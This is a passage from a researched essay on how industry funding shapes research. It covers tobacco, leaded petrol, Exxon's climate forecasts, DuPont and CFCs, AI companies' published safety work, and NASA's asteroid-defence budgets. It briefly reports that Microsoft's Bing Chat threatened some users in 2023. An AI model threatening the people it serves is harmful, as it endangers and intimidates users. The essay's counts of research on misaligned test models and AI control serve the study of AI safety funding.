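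A government can solve part of this by becoming the customer. Purchase guarantees for vaccines, for example, rely on the effect Finkelstein measured. But protection against an unknown pathogen depends more on early research, where she found no response. Waiting for demand to appear, as it did with Covid-19, works only if there is time to do the research and enough people who can do it survive.

The evidence applies more directly to dangerous technologies that sell well. A company that makes a protein design tool or a more capable AI system has paying customers, as do the makers of medicines and cars in these studies. If research on such products responds to sales as drug research does, doubling the market would roughly double the number of new products, whether or not anyone funds research into their risks.

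## Comparisons of industry-funded and independent research

A company that pays for research can influence the findings as well as the topic. To look for this influence, researchers collect many studies of one question, sort them by who paid, and compare the conclusions. They also score each study's methods, in case one group is better than the other. These comparisons work well in medicine, where most trial reports name their funders and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to combine. Researchers have published hundreds of them since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

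### Passive smoking and drug trials

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made one of the first comparisons in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They collected 106 review articles and sorted them by whether an author had ties to the tobacco industry, such as funding. Of the 31 reviews with industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

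Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Industry ties were the only factor that predicted the conclusion, and the odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 88 times as high for reviews that had them. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero called this "almost 90 times more likely", but a ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in shares. Reviews with industry ties reached that verdict 94 per cent of the time, about seven times as often as the others, at 13 per cent.

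The reviewers were all summarising much the same published evidence, so the tobacco companies can't have got their answer by funding more promising experiments. They may have picked reviewers who already doubted the danger. In that case the funding didn't change anyone's mind, though it could still have helped the doubters write more.

The effect in drug trials is far smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combines 75 papers that compare over 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. A ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

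| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

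If half of independent trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 per cent of sponsored trials did. (The workshop record has "about 30 times more likely", which must be a mistake for "about 30 per cent more likely".) The evidence on harms is too limited to show whether there is a difference.

Poor methods, as reviewers usually measure them, don't explain the gap. Sponsored trials were as good as the others at random assignment and follow-up, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). But the ratios come from simple counts, with no adjustment for which drug a trial tested or what it compared the drug with.

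This allows for an innocent explanation. A company drops most of its weak drugs after laboratory work and small trials, so the drugs that reach its large trials should succeed fairly often. A public funder may be testing older or more doubtful treatments. This difference in the treatments tested could account for some of the 1.27, but nobody knows how much. It can't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, although only six papers looked at that.

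Regulation may be one reason the effect was so much larger for passive smoking. Bero says the methods of drug trials usually don't differ by sponsor, largely because regulators set rules for them. Nobody set rules for reviews of passive smoking. Most research on catastrophic risk also lacks such rules, so sponsors may have more influence there than in drug trials. Two examples are not enough to establish this, however.

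### Choosing the question

A sponsor can produce a funding effect by choosing the question, designing the study or withholding the result. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications about eight industries, including tobacco, fossil fuels, gambling and medicines, and found companies doing all three. The review looked for cases of corporate influence, so it shows what companies have done but not how often.

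The choice of question is the hardest of the three to detect, because every study may be accurate. Suppose independent funders pay for 20 studies of exercise and obesity and 20 of sugar and obesity, and soft-drink companies add 40 more on exercise. A reader will find three times as many studies of exercise as of sugar, and all of them may be sound. Comparing the conclusions of industry-funded and independent studies won't reveal the companies' influence, because the comparison can't include studies that nobody ran.

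*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) found 36 studies of how industry money affects which questions researchers study. Nineteen of them compared research topics by funder and showed that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell. Another seven drew on internal company documents, and ten on scientists' accounts of their own experience.

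Ordinary commercial incentives can explain much of this pattern. Medical companies fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies fund more research on single nutrients than on whole diets, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Bero points out that a food company can add a vitamin to a breakfast cereal and advertise it, but doesn't profit directly when people change their overall diet.

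Other choices seem to steer attention away from a product's harms:

- Research paid for by gambling companies tends to look for psychological or genetic traits of addicts, Bero says, instead of features of the games.
- About 40 per cent of the food-industry projects in one study concerned lack of exercise and 10 per cent highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre of the chocolate maker Mars had published enough detail for such an analysis, so other food companies may differ.
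- Tobacco companies financed a Center for Indoor Air Research, whose peer-reviewed projects covered matters such as fumes from carpets and whether office plants clean the air. Bero says that none of them focused on secondhand smoke. The centre also ran projects without peer review that did, and these turned up in court cases.

A new industry can start shaping research topics very early. Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, and *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* reports that two universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies the following month. The topics included medical uses, growing the plants in a cold climate, and whether cannabis could help with the opioid crisis. These are reasonable things to study, but the research could also help to sell cannabis.

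Whether the public loses anything depends on what other funders do. If a government pays for the sugar studies, the soft-drink companies' preference for exercise studies does little damage. But governments often pay for less research than industry does. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017), a commentary on the Cochrane review, reports that the drug and device industry funds six times as many clinical trials as the American federal government. That figure does not measure the trials' size or value. Still, when industry funds so many more trials than the government, a question that interests no company can easily go without one.

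It is less clear how much companies change what university scientists study. In the studies that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed, scientists with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Opinions on whether this was a problem tended to depend on whether the scientist accepted such money. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* collects similar complaints from alcohol researchers, including one that the industry pays for only certain kinds of question, but these are opinions, not measurements.

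*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies finding that links with industry pull academic research towards private needs and others finding no significant pull. Most of this work relies on interviews, surveys and case studies, but scientists may not notice what has influenced them. They may also take up a topic because it is fashionable in their field, without knowing that company money made it so.

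### Designing the study and withholding the result

A company can make a welcome result more likely by testing its product against a weak alternative. A new painkiller may easily beat a placebo but do no better than a cheap older drug. A placebo trial can be honest and well run, but doctors can't use it to choose between the two drugs. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. An essay in the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of medical testing, also describes flattering comparisons as a form of sponsor bias.

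Companies usually keep close control of the trials they pay for, even when the papers have academic authors. The National Academies' record describes 200 industry-funded trials with academic authors. Sponsors helped design 92 per cent of them, analyse 73 per cent and report 87 per cent. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. The academics had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one trial. This control does not prove bias, because companies also have good reasons to supervise expensive trials that regulators will inspect.

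A funder's last opportunity to influence a study comes after the results are in. Company documents released through lawsuits covered 19 trials of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, as a treatment for nerve pain. The company never published seven of them. In some of the published papers, it replaced the outcome it had originally planned to measure with one that looked better.

Withholding results could by itself produce a difference as large as the one in the Cochrane review. In a simple example, half of all trials favour the drug, whoever pays for them. Independent researchers publish everything, while companies publish all their favourable results but withhold about four in ten of the unfavourable ones. In that case, 64 per cent of published company trials would be favourable, compared with 50 per cent of independent trials. In practice, independent researchers don't publish everything either,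 so companies would have to withhold a larger share of their unfavourable results to produce the same difference.

Researchers who don't work for companies also have interests, including their careers and pet theories. The James Lind Library essay says that sponsor bias is harder to study in non-commercial trials. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that money is different because a sponsor can spread one set of interests across a whole field. That seems right where a few companies fund much of the research, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore large foundations, which can also back one view across a small field.

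### What three AI companies published on safety

Companies have become more important in AI research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 38 per cent of papers at leading conferences had a company co-author in 2020, up from 22 per cent in 2000. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credits companies with nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024. "Notable" is a broader category than "largest", so the lower figure doesn't mean that companies' share has fallen.

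In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined which safety questions Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI choose to study. They collected 80 papers the companies had published between January 2022 and July 2024 and assigned each to the research area that fitted best. They also considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation, or make its systems more useful. The last column summarizes their answers.

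| Area of research | Papers | What a company could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful chatbots and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Easier hiring, possible help with future rules, indirect gains for products |
| Robustness: coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers can use AI where mistakes are costly |
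| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Limits could make systems less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers, but some of the work is very theoretical |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Little use for current products |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law, little gain in usefulness |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Bad publicity and possible legal liability |
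| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Hard to say whose system caused a failure |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little publicity value or link to regulation |

The first four areas account for 86 per cent of the papers, and each offers companies a fairly quick benefit. Even within human feedback, the largest area, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer ready-to-use methods to more speculative ones.

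A company that builds a deceptive AI model to study deception may alarm the public. It may also create evidence that it knew of a danger, which could count against it in a negligence case. These risks give the company a reason not to do the research at all, and a chemical company considering whether to test its own product for harm would have the same reason.

Commercial incentives don't predict the amount of research in every area. Interpretability had the second-most papers, although its commercial benefits are indirect. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain them. Only three papers dealt with honest systems, although such systems would be very useful to customers. The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so this is not an independent test of whether incentives predict research.

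The count is also incomplete. Delaney and colleagues searched partly by keywords in titles and included a paper from outside the company websites only if its first author worked for one of the companies. This method missed several DeepMind papers on interacting AI systems, so the zero in the table understates the company's work. They could not count unpublished research either. A company might withhold robustness work to avoid helping attackers, or other work to avoid helping competitors.

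Delaney and colleagues wanted the results to help other funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They identified three areas that might progress slowly without outside money: deliberately misaligned test models, interacting systems and safety by design. The British government was already spending £59 million on a version of safety by design. Companies do plenty of work on safety evaluations, but Delaney and colleagues thought other funders should support evaluations however much companies spend on them. Companies have reason to design tests that their own models will pass, and outside evaluators who want the companies' business have the same incentive.

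These findings cover the topics that companies chose to study in the period up to July 2024. They don't show whether companies reached more favorable conclusions about their own models than independent researchers did.

### Safety as a share of everything companies publish

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates how much of the same three companies' published research concerns safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Using only the titles, a language model estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if its safety probability was above one half, and fitted a trend for each company.

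The share of output devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that it might rank level with OpenAI if judged only by recent output.

Finke's result is weak evidence about what the companies do, as he largely accepts. He describes it as an accurate measurement with a doubtful connection to the thing of interest. A short blog post counts as much as a year's work by a large team. DeepMind lists papers, while the other two companies choose what to feature on their websites. Even the 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

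Safety's share of Anthropic's output could also have fallen only because the company published more on other subjects. If a company publishes 20 items on safety and 10 on other subjects one year, and 20 on each the next, safety's share falls from 67 to 50 per cent with no cut in safety work. Finke mentions that the people who build Anthropic's products may have begun to publish more. One reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where many of the company's safety posts appear, and Finke agreed that a new version should include it.

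Another reader pointed out that AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so even a better search of public work would miss most of the research that safety competes with. DeepMind does publish a lot of AI work for the natural sciences, which lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't show how it divides its effort on language models. Internal records of staff and computing power would be much better evidence than publications.

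### When only companies can do the research

Outside researchers who doubt a drug trial's results can often buy the drug and run another trial. Outside researchers can also test an AI model that a company has released, but they usually need the company's permission to study an unreleased model or to see how a model was trained. Most universities can't afford to build a comparable model. Companies may therefore dominate some kinds of safety research because nobody else can do it.

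That explanation fits some areas better than others. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities before its release requires access to that model, but interpretability research often doesn't. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability suits universities well because researchers can make progress on smaller models and publish the results.

Limited access also makes a funding effect harder to find. Bero notes that comparing studies by sponsor can't reveal bias if the maker of a drug has sponsored every study of it. The same is true of an unreleased AI model that only its developer has tested.

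## Company archives from tobacco, leaded petrol, fossil fuels and CFCs

A company's letters and memos sometimes show what it wanted from the research it sponsored, which comparing sponsored studies with independent ones can't do. In one memo, an employee of the cigarette maker Philip Morris asked for $6,000 to pay an outside expert for a report that would "discuss and refute claims that Marlboro marketing activities are aimed at children". Someone at the company had chosen the conclusion before the expert started writing. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes the memo, which is now in a public archive.

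### How the records became public

Whistleblowers leaked some of the tobacco companies' papers, and US lawsuits forced the companies to hand over many more. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* reports that the University of California, San Francisco, put them in an online library. The first research using such documents appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

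Journalists made the oil company Exxon's memos on climate change public in 2015, and Exxon later posted some of them itself. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) examines the chemical company DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, drawing on published sources and on officials who agreed to talk to the researchers. This is weaker evidence of motive than Exxon's memos, because the officials knew that outsiders would read what they said.

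Even a large archive has gaps. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal website that warns companies that if an engineer reports a possible design fault by email, an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. If employees heed such warnings, the lack of a damaging memo proves little. A damaging memo can also mislead, since it may express only one employee's view.

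### Tobacco

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a major medical journal published confirmation in 1950. In January 1954 the cigarette companies answered with the "Frank Statement", an advertisement in hundreds of American newspapers. They wrote that nobody had proved the link, promised to put their customers' health above every other consideration, and announced a research committee.

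The committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, followed the advice of John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced the chief executives that it was better to fund science than to shun it. They could then support scientists who doubted the link and keep the controversy alive without anyone having to fake a result.

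The committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of a foundation that sugar companies set up in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that he was well placed to pass on the sugar industry's methods, though his change of job doesn't prove that he did.

Internal papers revealed that tobacco companies knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine was addictive while they funded researchers who claimed that tobacco doesn't cause cancer. A 1989 planning document from a British tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary limits on marketing didn't work. The companies promoted the limits anyway, to avoid binding rules and keep their access to governments. Researchers could have shown from the published marketing codes that the limits failed, but they needed internal documents to show that the companies expected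 this.

The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between the tobacco companies and American states dissolved three industry research bodies, including the council and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had funded the studies of carpet fumes and office plants. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled against the companies under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. She found that they had deceived the public for decades about disease, addiction and secondhand smoke. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, she called their cooperation an illegal "enterprise" that was likely to continue.

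*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that Kessler banned the companies from rebuilding the research bodies in any form. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up their past profits. Her judgment came 52 years after the Frank Statement, so executives who approved the plan in 1954 could expect to retire long before any court punished it.

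### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors began to promote tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that makes engines run more smoothly. The additive poisoned a group of workers at a New Jersey refinery and killed five. Production stopped only briefly, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that ordinary drivers and pedestrians were in danger too. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that the poisoning would develop so slowly that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. A federal hearing followed a month later, and sales continued.

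For about the next 40 years, the industry paid for most of the research on lead and health. Much of it came from one laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, funded by General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive. The laboratory's director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical adviser. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the human body and does no harm below a certain level.

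Kehoe may have sincerely believed this. The companies had no need to suppress rival findings while hardly anyone else was producing them. Money was not the only reason there were so few. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* points out that the means to measure small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had already developed extremely clean methods of measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth. He found that industry, and leaded petrol in particular, had greatly increased the lead in the environment and in people. In 1965 he argued that the levels Kehoe considered natural were only typical of a polluted country. The American Petroleum Institute and the US Public Health Service had both funded Patterson, and both stopped soon afterwards. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't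 prove it. Patterson continued his research with other support.

In 1972 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a report on airborne lead for the Environmental Protection Agency. Several panel members and contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recalls that the agency did not rely on the report for its own health assessment, but the lead industry used it in publicity to claim that leaded petrol was safe.

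The EPA began to limit lead on health grounds the following year. By then, car makers had a commercial reason to accept unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were about to fit to meet emissions limits. General Motors, which had brought leaded petrol to market, now needed unleaded petrol. Nearly every country still used leaded petrol in the 1970s and 1980s, and the last one stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

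### Fossil fuels

Exxon employed scientists who studied climate change and published much of what they found. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the scientists' forecasts were in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections dated between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists had produced twelve of these with models they built or ran, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

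Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) matched the temperatures that followed, within the margin of error. The share rises to 83 per cent if several scenarios from the same graph count as one projection. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections.

Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and a forecast that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The last column corrects for wrong guesses about how much greenhouse gas people would emit.

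| Projections | Average skill | Average skill after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 that Exxon's scientists reported | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from Exxon's own models | 72% | 75% |
| 18 from academics and governments | 69% | 69% |

The company's scientists also expected researchers to be able to detect human-caused warming by about 2000. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had done so.

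In public, though, Exxon's strategy was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions", according to a 1988 public affairs memo. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that science could not yet support reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. An Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C.

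Exxon's public statements exaggerated the doubts that its own scientists had expressed. Managers couldn't know in 1982 that their model would prove accurate, but the company's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen, and they gave error margins similar to those of independent researchers.

ExxonMobil (Exxon until 1999) replied that those who talk about what "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. In 2019 it had won a New York case over whether it misled investors, but that case concerned how it accounted for the future costs of climate rules. Its best defence is that its scientists published in journals that anyone could read. Supran and colleagues count five peer-reviewed papers with projections. So Exxon did not hide its climate research as the tobacco companies hid theirs, but it misrepresented the state of the science to the public, most of whom don't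 read journals.

The critics have interests too. The Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard University funded the study by Supran and colleagues, and two of its three authors had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. They disclosed this work, and others can repeat the calculations using the published documents.

No settlement or judgment like those in the tobacco litigation has ended the practice. ExxonMobil's leaders made such claims until at least the early 2010s. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued the company and others.

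### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists in California proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and almost a quarter of the world's.

DuPont at first resisted restrictions on CFCs. It warned of damage to an $8 billion industry with 200,000 jobs and asked the government to wait two or three years for better science. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and joined other companies in giving academics $3–5 million to test the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Consumers didn't wait for the results, and companies such as Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from their sprays. The government then restricted CFCs.

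DuPont also spent about $70 million in the late 1970s looking for replacements for CFCs, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). It found several that might work, but they cost more. In the early 1980s, new scientific reports lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation, and DuPont stopped funding the research.

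In 1985 British scientists reported a large, unexpected hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions in September 1986. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production, followed a year later. In March 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

People still disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. DuPont later testified to Congress that it had acted voluntarily on the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists. The company announced its 1988 decision within about a week of the panel's report, which supports this account. One official testified that nobody discussed the financial effects that week.

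But scientific evidence doesn't fully explain DuPont's change of position in 1986. Researchers were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and DuPont saw no immediate danger. Greenpeace's campaign report *Du Pont* quotes a statement from early 1988 in which the company still maintained that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic CFC cuts.

DuPont also had reason to expect regulation. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 pushed regulators to act on ozone even under scientific uncertainty, as Pielke recalls in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. A treaty would be slower and milder than a strict American law, and it would also bind DuPont's European rivals. The earlier American limits on aerosols had not applied to those rivals, and American producers had lost about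 20 per cent of the world market as a result.

Greenpeace and others cite profit as the motive. The two main CFCs made little money, while DuPont expected the replacements to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, so a fifth of the volume would bring in at least the same revenue. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a technical breakthrough.

Profit can't be the whole explanation either, because DuPont had known of possible replacements for years and hadn't brought them to market. Customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal and cheap. In its 1986 statement, DuPont wrote that neither the market nor regulation had given companies the incentive to sell most of the replacements, which could be ready in about five years if that changed. This also helps explain why DuPont didn't act in the 1970s, a question the business school INSEAD (2026) still puts to its students.

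Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the Montreal Protocol needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. The order of events supports this conclusion. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and regulation created a market for CFC replacements that DuPont was well placed to supply. DuPont's spending on replacements passed $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

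The profits were less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set an end date for the most common replacement. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the same approach would work for climate change, because they expected the costs of preventing it to fall heavily on particular industries. The cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over many users, since CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

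### How well the comparison fits AI and biotechnology

All four industries sold a profitable product while other people bore much of the harm. Advanced AI fits that pattern, because a few companies and their investors would collect most of the profits and everyone would bear the risk of a catastrophe. Biotechnology fits it less well, because governments and universities do much of the research on dangerous pathogens, and the scientists usually compete for grants and publications rather than sales.

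AI companies also control much of the evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. Companies published 1,527 papers, which averaged 78 citations each, and universities published 3,578, which averaged 22. The companies' papers also had more citations in total, and this lead was even greater in research on safety and reliability. Citations measure attention, though, and the companies' papers may have received more of it because they were more useful.

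Many academics also have financial ties to the companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compared the technology industry's influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health. They found that a large majority of the computer scientists they examined had at some point worked for or taken money from a big technology company. They also cite a Reuters report on internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. These documents are some evidence of intent, but on a far smaller scale than the tobacco archive.

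A company can also keep quiet about its failures. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

Casper and colleagues argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more evidence, and that some opponents of AI regulation now do the same. They print unlabelled quotations about tobacco, climate change and AI and ask readers to guess which is which. They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before strict rules. Five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that the article did not disclose.

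Others think the demand for evidence is justified. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they know what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. His firm invests in technology companies, so he has a financial interest in the answer. But the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose acting on speculative estimates of risk, because there are no past data to check them against.

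Tobacco companies asked for more evidence while hiding what they had, but a person who has seen no good evidence and asks for some is doing nothing wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who wants more evidence as one camp, and accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone rules on what companies may build. They don't think it is a reason to postpone rules that make companies record and report risks, since those rules would produce the missing evidence.

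Some AI companies also warn publicly about the danger of AI, whereas no cigarette company in the 1950s asked the government to regulate cigarettes on the grounds that they might kill its customers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an interviewer in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI, and called for regulation. When asked who had elected him, he said no one had (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's share prospectus also includes risk warnings.

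According to CBS News, some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates the risks of AI to improve Anthropic's reputation and business. He replied that his concerns are genuine and that some of the company's claims can already be checked. DuPont's history shows that a danger can be real even when a company that asks for regulation gains from it. The useful test is whether a company also publishes findings that would reduce its sales, since Delaney and colleagues give bad publicity as one reason for companies to avoid some safety research.

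The owners of an AI company would also die in an extinction, which should make them more careful than cigarette makers, who could choose not to smoke. Ethyl's managers shared the danger from leaded petrol because they breathed the same air as other Americans, and DuPont's shared the danger from CFCs because they lived under the same ozone layer. This suggests that people can go on selling a product that endangers their own families if the danger seems remote or uncertain. The two cases are little evidence of how owners would act if they expected a sudden catastrophe, because the harms were slow and each manager's share was small.

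The largest difference is that nobody can study the victims of an extinction. Doctors could count smokers with lung cancer, Patterson could measure lead, and Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's forecasts against four decades of temperatures. An AI company's private forecast of catastrophe would show what its staff believed, but not that they were right. Proving that the company "knew" would therefore be harder, and the company could more easily keep saying that the science is unsettled.

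A biotechnology accident killed at least 66 people in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's role until 1992. Governments with weapons programmes can therefore have as strong a reason to hide a danger as any tobacco firm protecting its sales.

Governments sometimes act before there are victims. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole, and DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it still saw no immediate danger. But the hole could already be measured, and DuPont had other products it could sell in their place.

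## Budgets and grant records: who pays to reduce each catastrophic risk

Governments and donors pay to prevent some disasters that nobody alive has experienced. The search for dangerous asteroids has the clearest spending records, because NASA leads it and publishes its budget every year.

### Asteroids

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90 per cent of the asteroids and comets at least 140 metres wide that come near Earth's orbit. Congress provided no money for the job, and for about five years the search had less than $4 million a year, according to Casey Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). By 2019 NASA was spending about 40 times as much.

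Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space science. He argues that the case for the search was no stronger than in 2005, so the explanation must be political. The National Research Council had set out in 2010 what more money could achieve, but he thinks other interests mattered too:

- For 2011, NASA asked for about $20 million instead of $4 million. The government had just cancelled a return to the Moon and was considering a visit to an asteroid, and the request described asteroids as possible destinations for astronauts.
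- For 2014, NASA asked for $40 million. It wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and had to find a suitable one.
- In 2017 and 2018, Congress funded a spacecraft that would hit an asteroid to change its orbit, before NASA had formally proposed the mission. The laboratory in Maryland that managed it was about to run out of planetary missions of its own.

NASA's wording in the budget requests supports the first two explanations. The third is Dreier's inference. He rules out the Chelyabinsk meteor, which injured more than 1,000 people in Russia in February 2013, as a cause of the 2014 increase because the White House had settled the request before the meteor struck.

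The 2005 law still mattered because it gave auditors a target. In 2020 NASA's Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency ask for enough money to meet it, and NASA later committed funds to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45 per cent of the objects, up from 24 per cent in 2014, according to the Inspector General's audit *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The NASA office running the programme had one full-time civil servant. Tight budgets had delayed the telescope from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

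NASA had $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024, including $255.7 million for the telescope, according to its *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The request for 2026 was $304.2 million, in a budget that would have cut NASA's science funding by 47 per cent. Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million, as Jack Kiraly reports in *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). The rest of the programme's 2026 budget is less clear, because NASA still hadn't released its spending plan for the year in April 2026, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

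AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists, reports that a congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million for the telescope for 2027. Under NASA's 2025 plan, planetary defence funding would fall to $81 million in 2028, mostly because the telescope should be finished by then.

Asteroid defence has political advantages that efforts against other risks lack. In a Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans said that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. The work also provides contracts for laboratories and does not reduce any industry's sales.

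### Pandemics

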